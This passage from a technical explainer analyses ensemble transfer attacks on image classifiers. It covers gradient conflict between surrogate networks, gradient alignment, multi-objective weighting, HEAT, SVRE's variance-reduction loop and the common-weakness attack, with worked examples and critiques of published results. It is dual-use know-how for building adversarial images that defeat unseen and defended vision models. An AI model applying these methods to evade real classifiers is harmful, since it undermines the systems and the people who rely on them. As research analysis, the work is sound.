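Even a small positive cosine helps an attack. A step of size $\epsilon$ along the sign of surrogate 1's gradient changes surrogate 2's loss by approximately

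$$\epsilon \sum_i g_{2,i} \, \text{sign}(g_{1,i})$$

If the networks are as likely to agree at pixels with large gradients as at others, this equals $2a - 1$ times the largest change that any step within $\epsilon$ could cause. A sign cosine of 0.05 then gives 5% of that largest change, which is itself large for an undefended network.

Liu and colleagues mapped each network's predictions while shifting one image either along VGG-16's gradient or in a random direction. All the networks stopped recognising the image sooner along VGG-16's gradient than in the random direction, although the other networks' gradients were nearly perpendicular to VGG-16's.

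Averaging perpendicular gradients slows the attack on each surrogate. If $K$ gradients are perpendicular and equally long, their average has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{K}$ with each. With four surrogates, the cosine is 0.5, so each surrogate's loss rises half as fast as it would along its own gradient.

The combined gradient can't be almost perpendicular to every member's, although Liu and colleagues suggested that it is, which would explain why their one-step attacks didn't fully fool the surrogates. When the members' gradients are perpendicular to one another, the squares of the combined gradient's cosines with them add up to one, so with four members at least one cosine must be 0.5 or more in absolute value.

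Even when two gradients do conflict, their plain sum need not harm either surrogate. It lowers surrogate 1's loss only if

$$\cos(g_1, g_2) < -\frac{\lVert g_1 \rVert_2}{\lVert g_2 \rVert_2}$$

The combined gradient can oppose surrogate 1's gradient only if the conflicting gradient is longer than surrogate 1's. This can't happen when the two gradients have equal lengths, because the cosine between them can't go below −1.

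### Removing the opposing component

Zhang and colleagues propose a correction that they call gradient alignment. At each step, the attack computes every surrogate's gradient and compares each one with the mean of the others, $\bar g_{-k}$. If the two conflict, it removes the part of $g_k$ that lies along that mean:

$$g_k' = g_k - \frac{g_k \cdot \bar g_{-k}}{\lVert \bar g_{-k} \rVert_2^2} \, \bar g_{-k}$$

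It then adds up the gradients, corrected or not, and steps along the sign of the sum.

Suppose there are two surrogates and an image with only two pixel values, and the gradients are $g_1 = (1, 0)$ and $g_2 = (-1, 1)$. Their dot product is −1, so they conflict. Projection turns $g_1$ into $(0.5, 0.5)$ and $g_2$ into $(0, 1)$. The effect of a step on each surrogate's loss is approximately the dot product of the step with that surrogate's original gradient:

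| Step | Direction | Effect on surrogate 1 | Effect on surrogate 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| Projected sum | (0.5, 1.5) | 0.5 | 1 |
| Sign of the projected sum | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |

The plain sum helps only against surrogate 2, while the projected sum helps against both. But the attack uses only the sign of the projected sum, which loses the whole gain against surrogate 2. A step of $(0.5, 1)$ would raise both losses by 0.5, but a sign step can't do this because it moves every pixel with a nonzero gradient by the same amount. A real image has many more pixels, so a sign step can raise both losses by moving some pixels to increase one surrogate's loss and some to increase the other's, though the projection doesn't guarantee that it will.

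With three or more surrogates, projection no longer guarantees that even the unsigned step helps against all of them. Suppose $g_1 = (1, 0)$, $g_2 = (-2, 1)$ and $g_3 = (-2, -1)$. The mean of $g_2$ and $g_3$ is $(-2, 0)$, which is opposite to $g_1$, so the projection reduces $g_1$ to zero. Neither $g_2$ nor $g_3$ conflicts with the mean of the other two gradients, so both stay unchanged. The aligned sum is $(-4, 0)$, compared with $(-3, 0)$ for the plain sum. Both steps lower surrogate 1's loss, and alignment has removed $g_1$, the only gradient that pointed the other way.

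Zhang and colleagues also don't make clear what they count as a conflict. They describe the test as a cosine below zero, but their printed algorithm checks the product of the two gradients' signs, and their list of settings gives a threshold of 0.1. The projection removes a gradient's component along the mean of the others, even when it points the same way as that mean. So with a threshold of 0.1, a gradient with a cosine of 0.05 would count as conflicting and lose the small component it shares with the others.

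The measured gains from alignment are small. In the earlier comparison with four convolutional surrogates, alignment raised logit fusion from 82.3% to 83.6%, and the other two averages from 72.4% to 74.3% and from 73.5% to 74.8%. Giving each surrogate a different transformation of the image helped logit fusion three times as much. When Zhang and colleagues removed their tricks one by one in tests against five defences, removing alignment lowered results by 0.2 to 1.4 points.

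In tests of paired tricks, adding alignment to another trick usually raised average success against the defences by 0.5 to 1.6 points. The exception was a trick that collects extra gradients close to the original image, where alignment added 4.6 points. Gains of a point or two are roughly what one would expect if the gradients are mostly perpendicular, because alignment then has little conflict to remove.

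### Seeking a step that helps against every surrogate

Another approach treats each surrogate's loss as a separate objective and looks for a step that improves them all. Bui and colleagues start from a standard method of multi-objective optimisation, which chooses the weights that make the weighted average of the gradients as short as possible:

$$d = \sum_k w_k g_k, \qquad w = \arg\min_{w} \Big\lVert \sum_k w_k g_k \Big\rVert_2^2$$

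As before, the weights can't be negative and must add up to one. Since $d$ is the shortest such average, moving from $d$ a little way towards any $g_k$ can't make it shorter. That requires $d \cdot (g_k - d) \ge 0$, and so

$$g_k \cdot d \ge \lVert d \rVert_2^2$$

A small enough step along $d$ therefore raises every surrogate's loss, unless $d$ is zero. In the two-pixel example, the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, so $d = (0.2, 0.4)$, which raises both losses by 0.2. But the sign of $d$ is again $(1, 1)$, so a sign-based attack loses this balance too.

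$d$ is zero only if the gradients cancel exactly under some set of weights. That is very unlikely for four gradients in 150,000 dimensions, so a step that helps against every surrogate nearly always exists, at least until the image reaches the edge of its perturbation budget. It is harder to choose a step that divides the gains sensibly among the surrogates.

The shortest weighted average of the gradients tends to put the most weight on whichever surrogate has the shortest gradient. In Bui and colleagues' tests, EfficientNet's gradient had an average length of 0.98, while the other three averaged between 4.3 and 7.4. The exact solution would put all the weight on EfficientNet, given those lengths and the cosines they measured between gradients. Their approximate solver gave it 53% on average. The resulting images fooled EfficientNet 56% of the time and GoogLeNet only 37%.

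They therefore added a penalty that shifts weight towards surrogates the image hasn't yet fooled. If surrogates 1 to $s$ out of $K$ are already fooled, the penalty is

$$\Omega(w) = \sum_{k=1}^{s} w_k^2 + \frac{1}{K-s}\Big(1 - \sum_{k=s+1}^{K} w_k\Big)^2$$

When two of four surrogates are fooled, equal weights incur a penalty of 0.25, and putting all the weight on the other two reduces the penalty to zero. The method also minimises the length of the weighted average of the gradients, so fooled surrogates usually keep a little weight.

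The tests used 100 steps, a budget of 8/255 and adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks. An image counted as a success only if it fooled all four surrogates:

| Method | Four different networks | Four ResNet-18s |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 28.2% | 28.2% |
| Removing opposing components pair by pair | 28.3% | 28.3% |
| Shortest average | 25.2% | 32.5% |
| Shortest average with penalty | 38.0% | 41.0% |

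Removing the opposing components made almost no difference. Bui and colleagues conclude that the main problem in this setting is one gradient dominating the others rather than gradients conflicting, and the positive cosines they measured support this. Most of the improvement came from knowing which surrogates the image had already fooled. The worst-case weighting from the previous section also favours resistant surrogates, and it reached 35.8% on the four different networks without comparing gradient directions.

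A test on ImageNet supports the same conclusion. The surrogates were two adversarially trained networks and an ordinary ResNet-50. An untargeted attack with equal weights fooled the ResNet-50 almost every time. In the untargeted attack, the penalised method raised the share of images that fooled all three surrogates from 34.2% to 49.5%. In the targeted attack, it raised the share only from 30.3% to 30.7%. Such a difference is expected from the cross-entropy gradients derived earlier, because loss fusion neglects unfooled surrogates only when the attack is untargeted.

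These results are all on networks whose weights the attacker has. When Bui and colleagues made images on a ResNet-18, a MobileNet and an EfficientNet, the penalised method fooled all three 9.2 points more often than weighting them equally did. They then tested the images on groups of one surrogate and two new networks, a VGG-16 and a WideResNet. The gain fell to between 0.1 and 1.7 points, even though each group still included a surrogate. The benefit of balancing the surrogates better seems to transfer only weakly to new networks.

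### Extracting a shared direction

*Harmonizing Intra-coherence and Inter-divergence in Ensemble Attacks for Adversarial Transferability* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents HEAT, which looks for a direction the surrogates share. It stacks the gradients as the rows of a table and applies singular value decomposition, a standard way to find the main directions in a set of vectors. Each direction has a singular value that measures its strength. HEAT keeps just enough of the strongest directions for their singular values to make up 70% of the total, then adds those directions together, weighted by their singular values. It takes a trial step in the resulting direction, computes new gradients there, and averages them with adaptive weights.

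The strongest direction is not necessarily one on which the surrogates agree. It is the unit vector $v$ that maximises

$$\sum_k (g_k \cdot v)^2$$

and squaring makes opposition count as much as agreement. In the two-pixel example, that vector is $(0.85, -0.53)$. It raises surrogate 1's loss by 0.85 and lowers surrogate 2's by 1.38, and its singular value alone exceeds the 70% threshold. HEAT would therefore pick out the line along which the two surrogates disagree most.

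The decomposition also doesn't determine the sign of each direction, since $-v$ gives the same total as $v$, and Ma and colleagues' paper gives no rule for choosing it. If all the cosines are positive, as in Bui and colleagues' measurements, the strongest direction with the right sign raises every surrogate's loss.

HEAT nevertheless performed well in its developers' tests, which used the same four surrogates as the main AdaEA tests and a budget of 8/255. On ImageNet it averaged 44.1% over eight victims, compared with 38.3% for AdaEA and 18.4% for averaging the raw gradients (loss fusion). The 18.4% is surprisingly low, because Chen and colleagues reported 46.4% for equal weights with the same surrogates and budget, which is higher than HEAT's result. They ran 20 steps instead of ten, but that seems unlikely to explain a 28-point difference between the baselines.

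The gain also depends on the underlying attack. On CIFAR-10, HEAT beat plain averaging by 28.6 points with I-FGSM and 18.5 points with MI-FGSM. It beat AdaEA by 3.4 points with MI-FGSM.

In an ablation on CIFAR-10, adding the shared direction to plain averaging raised success on unseen models from 13.0% to 31.7%, and adding the adaptive weights raised it to 40.3%. One component of those weights depends on how well a surrogate's gradient aligns with the others. Ma and colleagues say that better-aligned surrogates get a larger factor, but their formula uses the reciprocal of the average cosine, which gives those surrogates a smaller one. The component added only 1.2 points, so the ablation is poor evidence for favoring either better-aligned or less-aligned surrogates.

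### Is disagreement noise or information?

Methods that remove conflicting components treat disagreement as noise. A simple model shows when that is reasonable. Suppose every network's gradient, including the victim's, is the sum of a part common to all networks and a random part of its own. If all the gradients have the same length and the cosine between any two is $\rho$, the average of $K$ surrogates' gradients has a cosine with the victim's of about

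$$\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{\rho + (1-\rho)/K}}$$

With $\rho = 0.05$, this is 0.05 for one surrogate, 0.09 for four and 0.16 for twenty. Averaging already cancels the random parts of the gradients, so projection adds little.

Conflicting gradients are more informative when the conflict is between families of networks. If transformers' gradients push a pixel one way and convolutional networks' gradients push it the other, the gradient of an unseen victim from either family will probably match its own family's. When AdaEA's filter leaves such a pixel unchanged, it gives up a possible gain against either family. A step chosen with some knowledge of the likely victims would do better.

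Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization*, argue that discarding conflicting components loses what is distinctive about each network. Their work concerns object detectors and the surface texture of simulated vehicles, so it may not carry over to classifiers. Instead of projecting, they transform the surrogates' gradients to be perpendicular and equally long, then take a weighted sum. This gives weak directions as much influence as strong ones, whereas HEAT gives the strongest the most. Both papers report better transfer than earlier methods, which suggests that neither choice is essential.

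Applying the transformation separately to small patches of the texture, rather than to the whole texture, raised the success rate from 71.0% to 82.1% on convolutional detectors and from 73.7% to 80.0% on transformers. A single cosine between gradients over a whole image may therefore hide strong agreement in one region and strong conflict in another.

Liu, Wang and colleagues also used gradient similarity to choose their surrogates, preferring detectors whose gradients differed. Two closely related detectors made a much worse pair than two dissimilar ones, and a fifth surrogate added little when the first four already covered its gradients.

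This may seem to contradict research on defences, which has found that attacks transfer better between networks with similar gradients. *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes an experiment with 16 pairs of small digit classifiers, half trained to have parallel gradients and half perpendicular ones. The median transfer rate was about 92% for the parallel pairs and 17% for the perpendicular ones. *Orthogonal Deep Models As Defense Against Black-Box Attacks* (2020) reports the same relationship on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

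The two findings are compatible because they concern different pairs of networks. An attacker benefits when a surrogate resembles the victim, but surrogates that resemble one another, like the three correlated ResNets in the previous section, add little. It therefore makes sense to choose surrogates that disagree and then look for what they have in common. SVRE does the latter by correcting single-surrogate steps towards the ensemble gradient, and CWA does it by favouring images at which the surrogates' gradients align.

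A higher success rate doesn't show that removing conflict helped, because extra gradient calculations or different weights could also have raised it. A more direct test would leave one network out, combine the other networks' gradients with and without projection, and compare each result's cosine similarity with the left-out network's gradient. Projection should raise the similarity if it mostly removes noise and lower it if it removes useful information about unseen models.

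## How does the variance-reduced ensemble attack work?

SVRE, the stochastic variance reduced ensemble attack, adds an inner loop to every step of an ordinary ensemble attack. Each pass through the loop uses one randomly drawn surrogate and corrects its gradient to keep it close to the gradient of the whole group. Xiong and colleagues took the correction from a method for training models.

### Variance reduction in model training

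Training a model means lowering its average loss over $n$ examples:

$$P(w) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_i \psi_i(w)$$

Computing the exact gradient of $P$ requires a calculation for each of the $n$ examples. Stochastic gradient descent uses one random example per step, which takes $1/n$ as much computation. Its gradient estimate is correct on average but varies from draw to draw, so training has to take small steps.

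Johnson and Zhang, in *Accelerating Stochastic Gradient Descent using Predictive Variance Reduction* (2013), proposed a remedy called the stochastic variance reduced gradient, or SVRG. From time to time the method saves a snapshot of the weights, $\tilde w$, and computes the exact gradient there. Each step then uses

$$v = \nabla \psi_i(w) - \nabla \psi_i(\tilde w) + \nabla P(\tilde w)$$

The last two terms cancel when averaged over all the examples, so the average of $v$ is still the exact gradient. When $w$ is near the snapshot $\tilde w$, each example has almost the same gradient at both points, so the first two terms nearly cancel and $v$ is close to the exact gradient whichever example was drawn.

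Statisticians call this device a control variate. It estimates the mean of a random quantity $X$ by subtracting a related quantity $Y$ from $X$ and adding back $Y$'s known mean. *On the Ineffectiveness of Variance Reduced Optimization for Deep Learning* (Defazio and Bottou, 2018) shows that this reduces variance only when the variance of $Y$ is less than twice its covariance with $X$. If the two are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the subtraction doubles the variance.

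A cycle of $m$ steps requires $n$ gradient calculations for the snapshot and two for each step, or $2m + n$ in total. *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods* (2026) gives the same count and points out that any comparison with other methods has to account for it.

SVRG has a mixed record on neural networks. Johnson and Zhang tested it on networks with a single hidden layer. Defazio and Bottou tried much deeper ones and found that the variance often exceeded that of plain stochastic gradient descent within the first 11% of the pass through the data after a snapshot, because the weights had already moved too far for the old gradients to be useful. In *A Coefficient Makes SVRG Effective* (2023), Yin, Xu and colleagues multiplied the correction by a coefficient that shrinks to zero during training. On ImageNet, standard SVRG lowered a large vision transformer's accuracy from 81.6% to 78.0%,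 while the version with the shrinking coefficient kept it at 81.6%.

### SVRE's two loops

In SVRE the surrogates play the part of the training examples and the pixels play the part of the weights. Each outer step starts from the current image $x_t$ and has four stages:

1. The attack runs $x_t$ through all $K$ surrogates and computes the gradient of the fused loss, $g_t^{ens}$. This is the snapshot.
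2. It makes a temporary copy of the image, $\tilde x_0 = x_t$, and sets an inner running sum $\tilde G_0$ to zero.
3. It repeats an inner step $M$ times. Each time it draws one surrogate $k$ at random, corrects that surrogate's gradient, adds the result to the inner sum and moves the copy.
4. It adds the final inner sum to an outer running sum, takes one step on the real image and discards the copy.

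The inner step, with step size $\beta$ and decay factor $\mu_2$, is

$$\tilde g_m = \nabla_x J_k(\tilde x_m, y) - \big(\nabla_x J_k(x_t, y) - g_t^{ens}\big)$$

$$\tilde G_{m+1} = \mu_2 \tilde G_m + \tilde g_m, \qquad \tilde x_{m+1} = \text{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{\tilde x_m + \beta \cdot \text{sign}(\tilde G_{m+1})\}$$

and the outer step is

$$G_{t+1} = \mu_1 G_t + \tilde G_M, \qquad x_{t+1} = \text{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{x_t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(G_{t+1})\}$$

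Xiong and colleagues set both decay factors to 1.0 and both step sizes to 1.6 pixel levels. They set $M$ to four times the number of surrogates, so an attack with four surrogates takes 16 inner steps.

On the first inner step, the copy is identical to $x_t$, so surrogate $k$'s two gradients cancel and $\tilde g_0$ equals $g_t^{ens}$ whichever surrogate was drawn. SVRE therefore differs from an ordinary ensemble attack only from the second inner step onwards, and with $M = 1$ it would be the same attack with some wasted computation.

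The loop moves a copy of the image and sums the 16 gradients collected along the way. Only this sum is used to update the real image, which moves by at most 1.6 levels in the direction of the sum, while the copy may have moved much further. SVRE is therefore also a look-ahead method, since it explores a path with the copy before updating the real image.

The inner momentum term combines gradients from different surrogates and different points on the path, and the outer one carries the totals from one real step to the next. With both decay factors at 1.0, the outer sum after ten steps contains all 160 corrected gradients at full weight. The printed algorithm doesn't normalise them as MI-FGSM does. Cross-entropy gradients are small while the surrogates still assign high probability to the true class, so the early ones probably add little to the sum.

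SVRE is equally likely to draw any surrogate at every inner step and has no adaptive weights, although Wang and colleagues group it with methods that adapt the surrogates' weights.

### A one-dimensional example

Suppose the image is a single number, and surrogate $k$'s loss is quadratic in the distance $d$ that the copy has moved from the snapshot:

$$J_k(d) = a_k d + \tfrac{1}{2} h_k d^2$$

The slope $a_k$ is the surrogate's gradient at the snapshot, and the curvature $h_k$ is the rate at which that gradient changes. If $\bar a$ is the average slope, the corrected gradient is

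$$\tilde g = (a_k + h_k d) - a_k + \bar a = \bar a + h_k d$$

The corrected gradient does not depend on the surrogate's own slope. If all the surrogates have the same curvature, it equals the exact ensemble gradient $\bar a + \bar h d$ at every distance, whichever surrogate was drawn.

If the curvatures are unequal, some dependence remains. The resulting variance is the variance of the curvatures times $d^2$, so it is zero at the snapshot and grows with distance from it. Allen-Zhu and Hazan prove a bound of the same form for SVRG in general in *Variance Reduction for Faster Non-Convex Optimization* (2016).

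Take two surrogates with slopes of 3 and −1 and curvatures of 0.2 and 0.8:

| Distance from snapshot | Uncorrected gradients | Corrected gradients | Ensemble gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 and −1 | 1 and 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3.4 and 0.6 | 1.4 and 2.6 | 2 |
| 10 | 5 and 7 | 3 and 9 | 6 |

At a distance of 2, the correction cuts the variance from 1.96 to 0.36, but at a distance of 10 it raises the variance from 1 to 9. By then the surrogates' gradients have come closer together on their own, so the correction subtracts a difference that no longer exists. In this example, the correction stops helping at a distance of about 3.3. If the two curvatures were swapped, the uncorrected gradients would move apart, and the correction would help at any distance.

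SVRE's settings let the copy move a long distance. Sixteen steps of 1.6 levels add up to 25.6, more than the budget of 16, so a pixel that keeps moving in one direction from the original image reaches the limit after ten steps. The correction is least reliable when the copy has moved this far. An obvious thing to try would be a coefficient that shrinks over the inner loop, as Yin and colleagues' coefficient does over a training run. Xiong and colleagues don't report the variance of the corrected gradients at any stage, so it isn't known whether SVRE takes enough inner steps for the correction to do harm.

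Random transformations can also interfere with variance reduction. Defazio and Bottou found that SVRG needs the same random crop or flip of a training image at the snapshot and at the current weights. If the transformations differ, the variance is above zero from the first step and stays higher throughout. Some of the attacks that Xiong and colleagues combine with SVRE resize the image at random before each gradient calculation, and their algorithm doesn't specify that both gradients of a surrogate should use the same resizing.

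### Is the corrected gradient unbiased?

Xiong and colleagues describe $\tilde g_m$ as an unbiased estimate of the ensemble gradient, meaning that its average over the draws equals that gradient. Johnson and Zhang's proof of this needs the overall objective to be the mean of the individual losses, as it is in an attack that uses loss fusion.

The experiments by Xiong and colleagues use logit fusion for the ordinary ensemble attack, and presumably for SVRE's snapshot as well. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks*, who introduced CWA, say that they ran SVRE with logit fusion. The inner loop still uses each surrogate's own loss. Averaging over the draws then gives

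$$E[\tilde g_m] = \nabla J_{loss}(\tilde x_m) - \nabla J_{loss}(x_t) + \nabla J_{logit}(x_t)$$

The average loss equals the logit-fusion loss plus the disagreement between the surrogates and their fused prediction. Writing $D$ for that disagreement turns the expression into

$$E[\tilde g_m] = \nabla J_{logit}(\tilde x_m) + \big[\nabla D(\tilde x_m) - \nabla D(x_t)\big]$$

The bracketed term is the bias. It is zero at the snapshot and generally grows as the copy moves away, so SVRE with logit fusion starts each inner loop as logit fusion and then becomes more like loss fusion.

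The drift can be large. Suppose two surrogates give the true class probabilities of 0.999 and 0.90 at the snapshot, and the inner loop then lowers the first to 0.01 while the second stays at 0.90. If the logits respond to the pixels in the same way at both points, the expected pull is 0.50 on the first surrogate and 0.005 on the second, whereas logit fusion would give each a pull of 0.384. The inner loop therefore acts almost entirely on the surrogate it has already fooled.

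The theory of SVRG therefore doesn't carry over to SVRE as people run it. Even with loss fusion, the attack uses only the sign of the running sum, and taking the sign of an unbiased estimate can introduce bias. This doesn't make SVRE a bad attack, since its measured success already includes the effect of the bias.

The printed algorithm has a further problem. It defines the snapshot gradient as

$$g_t^{ens} = \frac{1}{K} \nabla_x J(x_t, y)$$

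where $J$ is one of the three fused losses. All three already contain weights of $1/K$, so this divides by $K$ twice. With loss fusion and four surrogates, the corrected gradient would average

$$\nabla J_{loss}(\tilde x_m) - \tfrac{3}{4} \nabla J_{loss}(x_t)$$

The second division doesn't affect the sign of the estimate on the first inner step, when the two gradients are equal. But if a pixel's gradient then fell from 1 to 0.5, the formula would give −0.25, which points towards a lower loss. The extra factor is almost certainly a misprint, because the paper's text calls $g_t^{ens}$ the average gradient and claims that the estimate is unbiased, and neither is true with the second division.

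### Results against logit fusion

Xiong and colleagues compared SVRE with plain logit fusion under five underlying attacks, using 1,000 images and a perturbation budget of 16/255. The hold-out tests used four undefended ImageNet networks. A separate test used all four as surrogates to attack three adversarially trained models. They averaged SVRE's results over five runs because its random draws make each run different.

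| Underlying attack | Hold-out: logit fusion | Hold-out: SVRE | Adversarially trained: logit fusion | Adversarially trained: SVRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 62.83% | 79.02% | 22.43% | 34.05% |
| MI-FGSM | 84.13% | 93.59% | 44.03% | 54.21% |
| TIM (allows for shifted images) | 85.98% | 91.33% | 67.10% | 84.40% |
| TI-DIM (adds random resizing) | 93.28% | 96.14% | 83.10% | 93.02% |
| SI-TI-DIM (adds scaled copies) | 97.08% | 98.35% | 94.37% | 97.38% |

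In the hold-out tests, SVRE's gain over logit fusion shrinks from 16 percentage points with the weakest attack to 1.3 with the strongest, SI-TI-DIM. Much of this drop occurs because logit fusion with SI-TI-DIM already fails on fewer than 3% of images, leaving little room for improvement. The share of failures that SVRE removes varies less. It is 60% with MI-FGSM and between 38% and 44% with each of the other four attacks.

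Momentum is a simpler explanation for the gain under I-FGSM. I-FGSM has no momentum, but Xiong and colleagues kept the inner running sum when they combined it with SVRE, because it improved transfer. They were therefore comparing an attack that had some momentum with one that had none. In the same hold-out tests, logit fusion did 21 points better with MI-FGSM, which has momentum, than with I-FGSM.

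The largest gain against adversarially trained victims, 17.3 points, came with TIM. Xiong and colleagues also tested nine other defences, where SVRE with MI-FGSM raised average success from 48.78% to 56.03%. Success rose by 13 points against JPEG compression and by 15 against one of the leading entries in the 2017 contest. It rose by only one to three points against three defences, two that clean the image before classifying it and one that classifies many noisy copies.

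SVRE produced a clearly higher loss on the unseen victims, but not by fooling its own surrogates more thoroughly. Both attacks fooled the surrogates on more than 98% of images in the tests on adversarially trained victims, and the surrogates' average losses were similar.

### Inner steps and computing cost

The researchers varied the number of inner steps, $M$, from 0 to 32 with four surrogates. Success against the adversarially trained victims rose until about 16 steps and then fell. They suggest that too few or too many steps overfit the image to the current surrogates. They also varied the inner step size from 0.1 to 25.6 levels, doubling it each time. The best size depended on the underlying attack, but they kept 1.6 for all of them to avoid favouring SVRE.

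The best $M$ was chosen using the same three victims as in the main results, so those results may slightly overstate how well the attack works. The hold-out tests are more reliable evidence because none of their victims were used to choose $M$.

With four surrogates and 16 inner steps, each outer step needs $4 + 2 \times 16 = 36$ gradient calculations, nine times as many as plain logit fusion. Ten outer steps need 360 instead of 40.

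The attack could avoid some of these calculations by storing surrogate $k$'s gradient at $x_t$, which doesn't change during the inner loop, instead of computing it again at each draw. Johnson and Zhang mention this shortcut, which reduces a cycle to $m + n$ calculations. Storing a gradient for every training example is often impractical, whereas this attack would only need to store four. An outer step would then need 20 calculations with loss fusion. It would need 24 with logit fusion, because the logit-fusion snapshot doesn't supply the individual gradients. Reusing stored gradients works only if the underlying attack doesn't transform the image at random, or uses the same transformation throughout.

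SVRE uses nine times as much computation as ordinary MI-FGSM. To check whether this explains its gain, Xiong and colleagues gave MI-FGSM more iterations, up to the same 360 gradient calculations. MI-FGSM became less successful against unseen models as the iterations increased, and SVRE was still far ahead at 360 calculations, so the extra computation alone does not explain the gain.

The comparison with extra iterations doesn't show that the variance correction is responsible, because those iterations made the attack longer instead of adding a look-ahead. A closer control would run the inner loop with the exact ensemble gradient. Nine such steps take 36 gradient calculations, the same as one outer step of SVRE, and have no variance from sampling surrogates.

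That control is practical because the ensemble is small. With four surrogates, an exact gradient takes only twice as much computation as a corrected one. In training with 50,000 examples, it takes 25,000 times as much, which is why SVRG is attractive there.

### Does lower variance mean better transfer?

Chen, Zhang and colleagues object that reducing the variance of the gradients doesn't necessarily make an attack generalise better. In support, they cite a defence paper, *TRS* (2021), in which Yang, Li and colleagues train a group of networks so that adversarial images don't transfer between them.

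*TRS* proves limits on how often an image made on one network fools another. For a targeted attack, the lower limit has roughly the form

$$C - k\sqrt{1 - S}$$

where $S$ is the smallest cosine between the two networks' gradients on any input, and $C$ and $k$ are positive constants. The guaranteed level of transfer rises as the gradients become more alike. The link is tighter for smooth networks, whose gradients change slowly as the image changes. Without smoothness, two networks can have perpendicular gradients almost everywhere and still have decision boundaries close together, so that the same images fool both.

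Experiments on CIFAR-10 support this. A 50-step attack with full access to the networks and a budget of 0.01 reduced accuracy to 0% for a group trained only to have perpendicular gradients, and to 50.5% for a group also trained for smoothness.

This is good evidence that gradient similarity alone doesn't determine transfer. But it concerns the gradients of trained networks, which SVRE doesn't change. SVRE reduces the variance that comes from drawing one surrogate at random. *TRS* doesn't examine that variance, so it supports the objection only by analogy.

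A more direct reason to doubt the official explanation of SVRE is that plain logit fusion has no variance of this kind to reduce, because it uses every surrogate at every step and draws nothing at random. SVRG lowers variance compared with stochastic gradient descent, but not compared with exact gradient descent, which is the counterpart of logit fusion. SVRE is noisier than logit fusion, so lower variance can't be why it performs better. The look-ahead is a more plausible explanation, and the remaining randomness may also help by keeping the image from settling too closely on one fixed combination of surrogates.

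Xiong and colleagues come closest to a reply with their loss measurements. These show that SVRE raises the loss on unseen models without raising it much on the surrogates, as expected if the attack overfits less. This result supports the attack, but it is equally consistent with the look-ahead explanation.

Tang and colleagues make the related criticism that SVRE reduces the diversity of the perturbations that different surrogates produce. Their own attack, SMER, uses each surrogate's gradient uncorrected in its inner loop. Its strong results suggest that such a loop can work well without variance reduction, although SMER's normalisation or shuffled order could make up for the missing correction.

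## How does the common-weakness attack work?

The common-weakness attack (CWA) also visits the surrogates one at a time on a temporary copy of the image, but Chen, Zhang and colleagues give a different reason for doing so. They argue that an adversarial image transfers best if the loss around it is flat and if it lies close to the image that would best fool each surrogate. They call such an image a common weakness of the surrogates. One half of the attack promotes flatness and the other promotes closeness. Each half also works alone, so the experiments can measure how much each contributes.

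### Flatness and distance

Chen and colleagues describe the attack as lowering a quantity instead of raising the loss. Let $\ell_k = -J_k$, so that a low $\ell_k$ means classifier $k$ gives the true class a low probability, and let $x_k^*$ be the nearest image at which $\ell_k$ has a local minimum. A second-order expansion around that image gives

$$\ell_k(x) \approx \ell_k(x_k^*) + \tfrac{1}{2}(x - x_k^*)^{\top} H_k\, (x - x_k^*)$$

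Here $H_k$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply $\ell_k$ curves. The expansion has no first-order term because the gradient is zero at a minimum inside the perturbation budget. If the best image within the budget lies on its edge, the gradient there may not be zero, in which case the expansion needs a first-order term.

The attacker wants a low average of $\ell_k$ over all possible classifiers, including the victim. Chen and colleagues set aside the first term on the right, citing proofs that local minima in neural networks are about as low as the global one. Those proofs concern a network's weights during training, not the pixels of an image, so this step is a guess. They then work on the second term, using this bound:

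$$E\big[(x - x_k^*)^{\top} H_k (x - x_k^*)\big] \le E\big[\lVert H_k \rVert_F\big] \; E\big[\lVert x - x_k^* \rVert_2^2\big]$$

The Frobenius norm $\lVert H_k \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $H_k$, and it is small when the loss is flat. The right-hand side separates flatness from distance, so an attack can address them one at a time.

For a single classifier, the product of the two factors is always an upper bound. To average the factors separately over several classifiers, Chen and colleagues assume that sharpness and distance have zero covariance, though strictly the proof needs this for the squared distance. Suppose there are two classifiers and one pixel, with curvatures of 1 and 9 and squared distances of 1 and 9. The left-hand side is $(1 \times 1 + 9 \times 9)/2 = 41$, but the right-hand side is $5 \times 5 = 25$. The bound fails because the sharper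 classifier's optimum is also further away. If it were the closer one, the left-hand side would be 9 and the bound would hold.

### From distance to gradients

An attack can't easily measure its distance from each surrogate's optimum, so Chen and colleagues look for a substitute. Under the same quadratic approximation, the gradient at $x$ is $g_k = H_k(x - x_k^*)$, which means that $x - x_k^* = H_k^{-1} g_k$. If $M$ is the largest value of $\lVert H_k^{-1} \rVert_F^2$ among the surrogates, then

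$$\sum_k \lVert x - x_k^* \rVert_2^2 \;\le\; M \sum_k \lVert g_k \rVert_2^2 \;=\; M\Big[\Big\lVert \sum_k g_k \Big\rVert_2^2 - 2\sum_{j<k} g_j \cdot g_k\Big]$$

The published theorem leaves out the squared sum:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \lVert x - x_k^* \rVert_2^2 \;\le\; -\frac{2M}{K}\sum_{j<k} g_j \cdot g_k$$

On its own, the theorem suggests that the more the surrogates' gradients agree, the closer the image must be to every surrogate's optimum. Its statement puts no condition on $x$, but the proof in the appendix sets the summed gradient to zero, on the grounds that the image is already the best one for the surrogates as a group.

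Without that condition the inequality can fail. Take two surrogates and one pixel, with optima at −1 and 1 and a curvature of 1 for both:

| Position of the image | Gradients | Dot product | Mean squared distance | Published bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 and 2 | 8 | 10 | −8 |

At 0 the gradients cancel and the bound is exact. At 3 they point the same way because the image is far from both optima and on the same side of them. The bound is then negative, so no squared distance can satisfy it.

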